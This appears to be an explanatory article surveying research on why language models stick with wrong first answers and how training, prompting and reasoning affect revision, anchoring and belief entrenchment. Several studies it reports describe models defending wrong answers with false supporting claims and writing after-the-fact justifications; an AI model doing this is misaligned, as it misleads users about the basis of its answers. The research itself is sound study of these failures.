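# Training AI models to abandon a wrong first answer

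## What it means for a model to revise its first answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often keep an answer once they have written it, even when they could recognise it as wrong in another setting. They may then justify the answer instead of testing it. Since about 2023, researchers have measured this tendency and tried to reduce it through training. Some give a model a deliberately wrong answer to start from and reward it for reaching the right one. It is hard to tell, though, whether a model trained this way changes its answer for a good reason, has picked up a habit of switching, or has only learned to write "wait, let me check".

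### Why an early mistake persists

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the question and everything it has written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y1 to yT, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, write the probability of the whole answer as a product:

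p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | y1, x) × … × p(yT | y1, …, yT−1, x)

A model generating text does not delete the tokens it has already written. It predicts each new token from the question and everything it has written so far, so an early wrong token influences every later one. In ordinary writing, reasons for "no" usually follow the word "no", so a wrong "no" makes reasons supporting it more likely to come next. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this effect in terms of learned associations, where a false premise or a repeated wrong answer makes further wrong text more likely.

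Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT defended wrong first answers with false claims that they often rejected when asked about them separately. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that a model cannot work out in a single step: whether a number is prime, whether some US senator fits two descriptions, and whether a chain of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" before any working about 96% of the time. Asked whether 10733 is prime, it said no and gave the factors 3 and 3577, whose product is 10731. In a fresh session, it correctly denied that 10733 is divisible by 3. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. A bias towards "no" could explain both replies about prime numbers,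 but not the results on senators and flights, where the mistake was a "yes" and the later rejection a "no".

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut error rates sharply, but a mistake in an early step could still lead to false claims in later ones. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained such a claim.

### The basic terms, with one sum

A model's first answer is the answer or line of reasoning it first settles on, before any later checking. For example, a model asked "What is 17 × 24?" might take 17 × 4 to be 58 instead of 68 and write 398 as its first answer. The correct answer is 408.

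A prior commitment is any answer or partial reasoning already in the model's output when it continues, such as the figure 398 or the line "17 × 4 = 58" on its own. The text counts whether the model wrote it or someone else inserted it.

Placing a wrong answer in the model's own output requires a prefill, which is text inserted at the start of the output that the model must continue as if it had written it. For example, a researcher might insert "17 × 24 = 398, because" and let the model continue. Claude Platform Docs' *Create a Message*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that if the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, the response continues directly from it. Some Claude models now reject such requests, so openly downloadable models are easier to use in these experiments. A wrong start is a prefill or an earlier attempt that contains an error and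 leads towards a wrong answer.

Revision means changing an answer because the question or the evidence shows it to be wrong, and keeping it otherwise. For example, a model that first answers 398 for 17 × 24 revises when it recomputes 17 × 4, gets 68 and changes its answer to 408. If it had answered 408 at first, recomputed and kept that answer, it would have done equally well by this definition, even though the answer did not change.

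After-the-fact justification is reasoning that a model writes to support an answer it has already fixed, and that would not have changed the answer. For example, after answering "398", the model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, and together that makes 398". This looks like the calculation behind the answer, but whether it is depends on what the model would have done if the sum had come out differently, which readers can't tell from the text alone.

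Over-revision is the opposite failure, in which a model drops a correct answer or abandons a correct line of reasoning without good reason. For example, a model might write the correct answer, 408, say it should double-check, and then give 398 as its final answer.

### Four outcomes of a second look

When a model reconsiders its first answer, it can keep a right answer, change a right answer to a wrong one, fix a wrong answer or keep a wrong one. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It then fixes 10 of the 40 wrong answers but changes 6 of the 60 right ones to wrong ones, ending with 54 + 10 = 64 right. The rise in accuracy from 60% to 64% doesn't show that 16 answers changed.

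Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split the result into two rates. Their confidence level is the share of initially right answers that are still right afterwards, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Their critique score is the share of initially wrong answers that come out right, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. Final accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the model was right and wrong to begin with:

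final accuracy = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.64

Very different behaviour can produce the same total. All three models below start with 60 right answers:

| Behaviour | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Confidence level | Critique score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 6 | 10 | 90% | 25% | 64% |
| Almost never changes | 0 | 4 | 100% | 10% | 64% |
| Switches most answers | 30 | 34 | 50% | 85% | 64% |

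Real models differ in much the same way. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Yang and colleagues found that a second look raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral kept 98.5% of its right answers and fixed 5.4% of its wrong ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 75.7% and fixed 58.8%. With two options, switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one, so a high critique score on such questions may reflect readiness to switch as much as ability to find errors.

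Changing the prompt mostly moved models along this scale. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three question sets, a prompt that stressed confidence raised the confidence level from 90.9% to 96.2% and lowered the critique score from 29.3% to 14.6%. A prompt that stressed criticism raised the critique score to 48.7% and lowered the confidence level to 67.8%. Neither prompt made the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these two rates don't show whether a wrong answer stays wrong because the model resists changing it or because the question is too hard for the model.

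### How training can change the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to produce each next token of an example text. If the example contains an error followed by a correction, the model learns to write both unless the trainers mask the error, which excludes it from the training signal. The model then still reads an error such as "17 × 4 = 58" but does not learn to produce it.

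Yang and colleagues gave Llama2-7B a question and a first answer as context and trained it only on the final answer. When every first answer in the training data was wrong, the model learned to change nearly every answer. On BoolQ, its critique score (the share of wrong answers it corrected) reached 98.9%, while its confidence level (the share of right answers it kept) fell to 1.3%. Training on a mixture of right and wrong first answers gave a critique score of 57.8% and a confidence level of 83.7%, and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0% after revision. A high rate of fixed mistakes therefore means little unless the same model is also tested on right answers it should keep.

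Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs instead of finished examples. The model samples several complete outputs, called rollouts. A program or another model then scores them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Both methods require choosing whose mistakes to use. They can be sampled from the model being trained ("on-policy") or come from another model or a person ("off-policy"). Off-policy mistakes are easy to collect, but the model might never make them itself. On-policy mistakes become outdated as training changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared a model trained on correct solutions sampled afresh from its current version with one trained on solutions sampled once from the starting version. The two performed equally well early on, but the model trained on fresh samples later did clearly better. That experiment used correct solutions, but saved mistakes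 presumably become less useful in the same way. Who appears to have written an error can also matter, because models sometimes correct errors in a user's message that they miss in their own, a gap known as the self-correction blind spot.

Many of the methods in this field use an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and gives each an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training pushes that rollout up or down:

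advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful rollout 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. When rewards can only be 1 or 0, the setting that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) analyses, these values depend only on the share of successes, and a success gets a larger value the rarer it is. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by three instead of four in the variance gives 1.5 and −0.5.

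If all four rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a wrong start that it never escapes. When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout begins with "17 × 4 = 58" and recovers to reach 408, the tokens in the error get the same advantage of 1.73 as the tokens in the recovery. Masking can exclude an inserted error from that calculation, but an error that the model makes by itself halfway through is normally included.

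### The early findings on unaided self-correction

In 2023 it was unclear whether models needed special training to revise their answers, because several papers had reported gains from simply asking a model to review its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran such methods and found that some of the gains arose because the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's accuracy, also without it, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two on a sample of 200 problems.

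GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round of review, depending on which of three differently worded prompts it received. The model seems to have been reacting to the request more than finding errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) attributed the weakness to detection, since models could correct a mistake once they knew where it was.

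A critical survey of 2024 by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar diagnosis. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, and the bottleneck was producing that feedback. The survey found no major study showing that prompting alone worked on general tasks in a fair test. Besides leaked answers, it objected to studies that began with a needlessly poor prompt and then credited self-correction with the recovery. It identified three conditions under which self-correction did work:

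- reliable outside feedback is available, for instance from running a piece of code;
- the model has had large-scale fine-tuning for the purpose, often on more than 100,000 examples;
- checking an answer is far easier than producing it, as with a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

### What has changed since

Newer models often improve their answers when they review them without outside help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on seven kinds of task and found improvement on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on it rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without the model changing any right answers to wrong ones. These results fit the survey's third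 condition well and make the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves outdated.

On the other tasks, revision looks less like checking. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, the same model fixed 12.75% of all answers and spoiled 13.25%, so accuracy barely changed even though about a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it changed well over half of its correct first answers to wrong ones. A second attempt can therefore raise the score even when the model is poor at identifying which of its answers were wrong. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

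Repeated rounds of revision carry a similar risk. Rahmani and colleagues gave six models up to five chances to revise. When the models wrote free-form answers, they corrected many mistakes in the early rounds but increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones in later rounds. They made few changes of either kind when choosing from fixed options.

The bigger change is that models now often check their work within a single answer, without being asked. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarding correct final answers in a set format but not the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly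 became much more common in its reflections. Neither the accuracy figures nor the frequency of "wait" shows how many problems the model solved by abandoning a wrong first answer.

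## How often models change their first answer when left to reason

A model can write "wait" many times in its reasoning without changing its answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often eight reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before giving a final answer, change their answers. Once these models had written down an answer, over 90% of their further checks ended at the same answer. Checks that corrected a wrong answer mostly made up less than 2% of the total.

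### Counting changes in mathematical reasoning

The eight models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each produced 3,427 rollouts on five mathematics benchmarks without being asked to reconsider. The benchmarks ranged in difficulty from MATH500, where the best models score above 95%, to the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a much harder American competition.

To find the answers, Kang and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each rollout line by line and list every line that gave an answer or came within one trivial step of it. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of N, the line "N = 123456" counts as the answer 456. They call each of these a candidate answer, and the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. A program then marked every candidate right or wrong. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they looked at.

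The 2% figure is the share of reflections that corrected a wrong answer. The share of mistakes that the models fixed could be higher, because many reflections came after a right answer, when there was nothing to fix. Suppose a model solves ten problems. On nine of them its first answer is right, and it restates that answer five times. On the tenth it starts with a wrong answer, corrects it and stops. The model has fixed its only mistake, but only 1 of its 46 reflections, or about 2%, was a correction.

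Comparing accuracy before and after reflection better shows how many mistakes the models fixed. The table gives these figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The last column divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, so it reflects corrections minus any right answers the model changed to wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Candidate answers per rollout | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of mistakes fixed |
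|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 5.8 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 6.1 | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH500 | 6.9 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

Qwen3-8B fixed about two-thirds of its few mistakes on MATH500 and almost none on AIME 2024, although it also checked itself more often on the easier problems. Some of the MATH500 corrections may not be real, because about 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty and gpt-oss-120b may have misread some of the 7.8% of first answers counted as wrong. The AIME 2024 result is more certain, since none of the eight models gained more than 2.1 percentage points there and one lost 1.2. Models seem to correct mistakes on problems they are able to solve, but rarely on hard ones.

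Averaged over the five benchmarks, reflection after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These gains were small for the amount of extra reasoning, especially in some models. Mistral's Magistral-Small wrote an average of 9,465 tokens before its first candidate and 6,477 after it, for a gain of 3.0 points. When Kang and colleagues used a small model to detect Qwen3-8B's first candidate and stopped the reasoning there, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and the reasoning became about 30% shorter.

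This method starts counting at the first candidate answer, so it misses any earlier change in the reasoning. If a model working out 17 × 24 writes "17 × 4 = 58, no, 68" and then gives 408, its first candidate is right and the correction isn't counted. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,300 tokens before its first candidate and 3,700 afterwards, so it could have made many corrections that weren't counted. The results show that models rarely overturn a complete answer, but not how often they abandon a wrong line of reasoning before reaching one.

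### What training on longer reasoning adds

Training on reasoning with more checks makes models more accurate, but mainly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues collected correct rollouts in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and cut them off at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each set.

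Training on Qwen3-8B rollouts cut at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections accounted for 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. The training sets probably contained few corrections to learn from, since the researchers had selected rollouts that kept repeating the right answer.

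In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems for which they had one rollout where Qwen3-8B replaced a wrong answer with a right one and another where it only confirmed right answers. They varied the share of problems for which the training data used the correction from 0% to 100%. The Llama model followed a wrong candidate with a right one 5.0% of the time when trained without corrections and 5.3% of the time when trained on corrections for every problem. For the Qwen model, the rate went from 4.1% to 3.6%. Accuracy showed no trend in either model.

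This looks very different from the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which Llama2-7B learned to change nearly every answer. In that experiment, the first answer was always wrong and always came right before the model's reply. A correction somewhere in thousands of tokens of reasoning is presumably much harder to learn. Also, the mistakes in the second experiment came from Qwen3-8B, not from the models being trained.

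Reinforcement learning produced much the same result in the two cases that Kang and colleagues checked. MiroMind-M1-RL-7B's first answers were 7.7 points more accurate than those of the model it started from, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Training can therefore make a model much more accurate, and its reasoning longer, with little improvement in how well it corrects finished answers.

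### Why models keep checking a right answer

If most checks confirm the answer, models must often start checking for some reason other than noticing a mistake. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2025) traces many of these checks to a quick guess the model makes when it reads the question. When the guess disagrees with the answer the model later works out, the model tends to keep checking even if the worked-out answer is right. For instance, when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 counted three but kept doubting the result, apparently because its guess was two.

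Dang and colleagues got models to guess by using a prefill that ended the reasoning before it began, and sampled 64 of these immediate answers to each question. They then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the model's reasoned answer. Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. This held for three models on tasks that included counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME problems. The guesses were usually poor. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% right by guessing and 76.7% by reasoning.

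Hard questions might cause both bad guesses and long reasoning, but the models took about as long to reach their first answer in both groups, and the difference arose afterwards. Dang and colleagues also ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to test for causation.

In one experiment, researchers deleted the question from the model's context as soon as it had written an answer, which shortened the text after that point by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, for example from 11 to 14 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Most of the improvement seems to have come from problems on which the model had previously repeated itself endlessly.

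In the second experiment, the researchers changed the model's first guess by fine-tuning the model on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave either the right or the wrong answer to a letter-counting question. They then asked the model that question. Training on the wrong answer lengthened the reasoning from 356 to 455 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%, compared with training on unrelated wrong statements. Training on the right answer shortened the reasoning from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%, compared with training on unrelated right statements.

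These results make "wait" a poor sign that a model has found a mistake. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied checks that merely affirm what the model has already written, often after a correct step. Another model identified these checks in the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 80.6% accuracy, measured against hand-made labels. It was often uncertain whether R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would begin such a check. When the researchers sampled again from the same point, it sometimes continued the solution instead.

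Liu and colleagues then blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a probability below a set threshold. At the best reported setting for each of five models, reasoning became 8% to 19% shorter and average accuracy changed by less than one point. The thresholds were 0.7 or 0.9, high enough to block many other kinds of reflection too. The models could still check their work using other phrases, such as "let me double-check", so the experiment shows that many uses of "wait" are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that models can do without checking.

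### Whether reasoning strengthens the starting belief

A program can check whether a new answer to a mathematics problem is better than the old one, but a forecast or a disputed opinion may have no known answer to compare with. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs only the model's beliefs before and after reasoning. It tests for belief entrenchment, a tendency for reasoning to push a belief further in the direction it already leaned.

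The measure rests on a rule about rational belief. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, but expects to say 75%, on average, after an hour of thought. The forecaster then already has reason to say 75% now. New considerations can move a rational person's belief up or down, but the expected change, given the starting belief, is zero:

E[Δb | starting belief = p] = 0, for every p

Here Δb is the final belief minus the starting belief. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. To test for it, He and colleagues take many questions and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

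Δb = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose that starting beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 end on average at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The changes are −0.05, 0 and +0.05. Between the lowest and highest starting beliefs, the belief rises by 0.4 and the change rises by 0.1, so the slope is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The low belief fell and the high belief rose, which is the pattern expected from entrenchment. A rational reasoner would have a slope of zero, and a negative slope would mean that beliefs tended to move towards the middle.

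He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, posts from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions), and whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o then read the text and gave a probability after each step. The "belief" in these results is therefore what an outside reader would conclude from the reasoning, which may differ from anything inside the model. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72.

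The scores without any special instructions were as follows:

| Model | Forecasts, step by step | Opinions, step by step | Papers, step by step | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, debate | Papers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 | −0.044 | 0.094 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 | −0.093 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
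| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 | −0.020 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 | −0.014 | 0.092 | 0.123 |

These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift over a whole answer can be larger. Including the runs with special instructions, 51 of the 54 step-by-step scores were positive. Entrenchment was weakest in forecasting and stronger on questions that call for judgement. The two analyses by He and colleagues differ on whether it was worse for opinions or paper reviews.

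In the overall analysis, DeepSeek R1, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, was clearly less prone to entrenchment than the others. Debate also reduced entrenchment overall, but its effect varied by subject. In the table, debate brought the average score close to zero for forecasts but raised it for paper reviews. Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions made little difference, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction.

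He and colleagues compared the Martingale Score with accuracy for forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Among the step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale Score near zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of about 0.04 went with one above 0.25. They did not show the same link for paper reviews, possibly because conference decisions are unreliable. The forecasting link is a correlation across models and prompts, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

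The score also cannot show whether a model's reasoning on a particular question was biased. A model that moves from 70% to 75% may have found a good argument, and only the pattern over many questions is suspicious. Even that pattern may come from a poorly calibrated starting belief. If events that a model first puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, reasoning that moves it to 80% improves the forecast but still produces a positive slope. This is unlikely to be the main explanation in forecasting, where higher scores went with worse forecasts, but there is no similar check for the opinion questions.

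### When new evidence contradicts the answer

He and colleagues gave the models no new information while they reasoned. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models new facts one at a time, in logic problems where a program could work out the right conclusion after each fact. A problem might state that members of a category normally have a certain property, and later that one member is an exception. The categories have invented names, so a model cannot rely on general knowledge. After each new fact, the model must answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the conclusion holds.

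To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had just said "yes". They compared how often it answered correctly when the next fact supported the conclusion and when the next fact defeated it:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 tested combinations of model and problem type. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, 0.94, on problems about general rules and their exceptions. When a new fact meant the conclusion no longer held, it almost always kept its "yes" and gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time.

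Qwen3-32B's gap on the same type of problem fell from 0.67 when it answered directly to 0.01 when it reasoned at length first. That fits DeepSeek R1's low Martingale Scores, but long reasoning doesn't reliably remove the gap. GPT-5-mini, the only other reasoning model in the test, also had a gap of 0.67 on these problems, though it had almost none on problems about inherited properties.

When Sadhu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini what effect a defeating fact had, it correctly answered 95% of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion. Yet it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20% of those cases. Noticing contrary evidence and acting on it therefore appear to be separate steps.

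The gap also depended on the order of the questions. Gemma-4-MoE had no gap when it judged the conclusion before the effect of the new fact, but a gap of 0.26 when the order was reversed. A general preference for "yes" could also explain part of the bias. A model that always said "yes" would score 100% after supporting facts and 0% after defeating ones, for a gap of 1, so the bias gap alone can't separate this preference from attachment to an earlier answer.

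### Repeated mistakes in open-ended work

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a task that, like many practical tasks, has no single right answer but does have rules. The models had to produce new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models could write questions from scratch or find suitable trick questions elsewhere, but they could not copy any existing test question.

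Three models judged the results, and a question failed if any of them found a fault. At first, 23% of the questions passed. The researchers then told each model which of its questions had failed and asked it to explain why and try again, which raised the pass rate to 44%. Of the new attempts that failed, 85% failed for the same kind of reason as before. For example, o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads after wrongly arguing that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it defended that choice and submitted the riddle again.

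Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from having another attempt. A plain retry did about as well as two of the three forms of written self-criticism, and models marketed for reasoning had no advantage. The 85% figure is only about ten points above what chance alone would have produced, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The judges' verdicts also agreed only moderately with human raters' verdicts. And since the researchers pointed out the failures, the experiment tests whether models can repair a known fault, which should be easier than finding one unaided.

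The models in that study are now well behind the frontier, but newer ones also fall short on professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Both results are based on finished work, so they don't show how often the models changed a first answer.

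## Anchoring on an answer the model can see

A model might stick to its first answer simply because it can see that answer when it tries again. People show a similar effect with numbers, which psychologists call anchoring. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants the number 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, although the number was irrelevant. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) put similar questions to six small language models and mostly found shifts in the same direction, but the size of the shift varied widely between models.

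### How far a number moves an estimate

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured anchoring with an index that compares a model's estimates after it has seen a high number and a low one:

anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the numbers. Suppose a model sees 150 in one prompt and 67 in another, and answers 110 and 90. The index is ln(110/90) / ln(150/67), which is 0.20 / 0.81, or about 0.25.

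Jhang asked models 50 factual questions, showing them a number with each one and telling them it was randomly generated. Qwen3-8B's estimates closely followed the random numbers, with an anchoring index of 0.946, while gpt-oss-120b's index was 0.039. Asking for five weighted estimates in a single reply and averaging them lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.197. Writing down several candidates can therefore weaken an anchor in one model and strengthen it in another, though these are descriptive averages, not confirmed effects.

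How strongly an anchor affects a model seems to depend largely on whether the model already knows the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0 on general knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People usually fall between these extremes because they often know part of the answer. Confidence may matter more than accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence were swayed even when they were accurate.

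Findings conflict on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. In earlier work that Jhang reviews, Takenami and colleagues saw less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, but Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still anchored when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchoring number. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models business decisions to make, with and without an irrelevant number. With the number present, their choices moved towards it by an average of 16% of the answer scale, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

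The type of question may explain part of this disagreement. Kraishan's scenarios called for judgement, so the models had no known fact to compare with the number. The test also had only five anchoring scenarios, and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning, however many it was allowed. An instruction to restate the numbers before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The reduction was only 1.5% of the scale and was not statistically significant.

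### Showing or hiding the first answer

A model's own answer could anchor it as much as any other answer it can see, or more strongly because the model treats the answer as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities in an experiment at Google DeepMind and University College London.

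Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then gave it a second prompt containing the same question, its first answer and advice that supposedly came from another model. They left the first answer visible in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The model has no memory of the earlier exchange beyond the text in its prompt, so hiding the answer removes it completely, which is impossible with a human participant.

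The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was replaced with "xx". The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. Each of 2,000 questions had 36 versions, which combined two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels.

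Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed 13.1% of its first answers when it could see them and 32.5% when they were hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the adviser disagreed.

A "change" in the hidden condition is a second attempt that produced a different answer. Judging from the averages, this happened about 12% of the time without advice, as expected from a model that samples its answers and is often unsure. The visible answer removes this random variation, which explains part of the gap. But it also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it gave the model no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

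They call this effect choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for being more confident in an answer, and more reluctant to change it, because you see it as your own choice.

### What the control experiments rule out

To test whether Gemma had copied the visible answer without processing the question again, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so blind copying cannot be the full explanation. The right answer was obvious here, so the result does not show that Gemma would catch a subtle error. The 74.5% is also an average over different kinds of advice, not the rate at which Gemma corrects such errors unaided.

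Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the first answer were both visible. Gemma still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Ordinary anchoring should occur no matter who supplied the answer, so this result suggests that the bias depends on whether the answer is presented as Gemma's own. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made Gemma more likely to disregard that model's answer.

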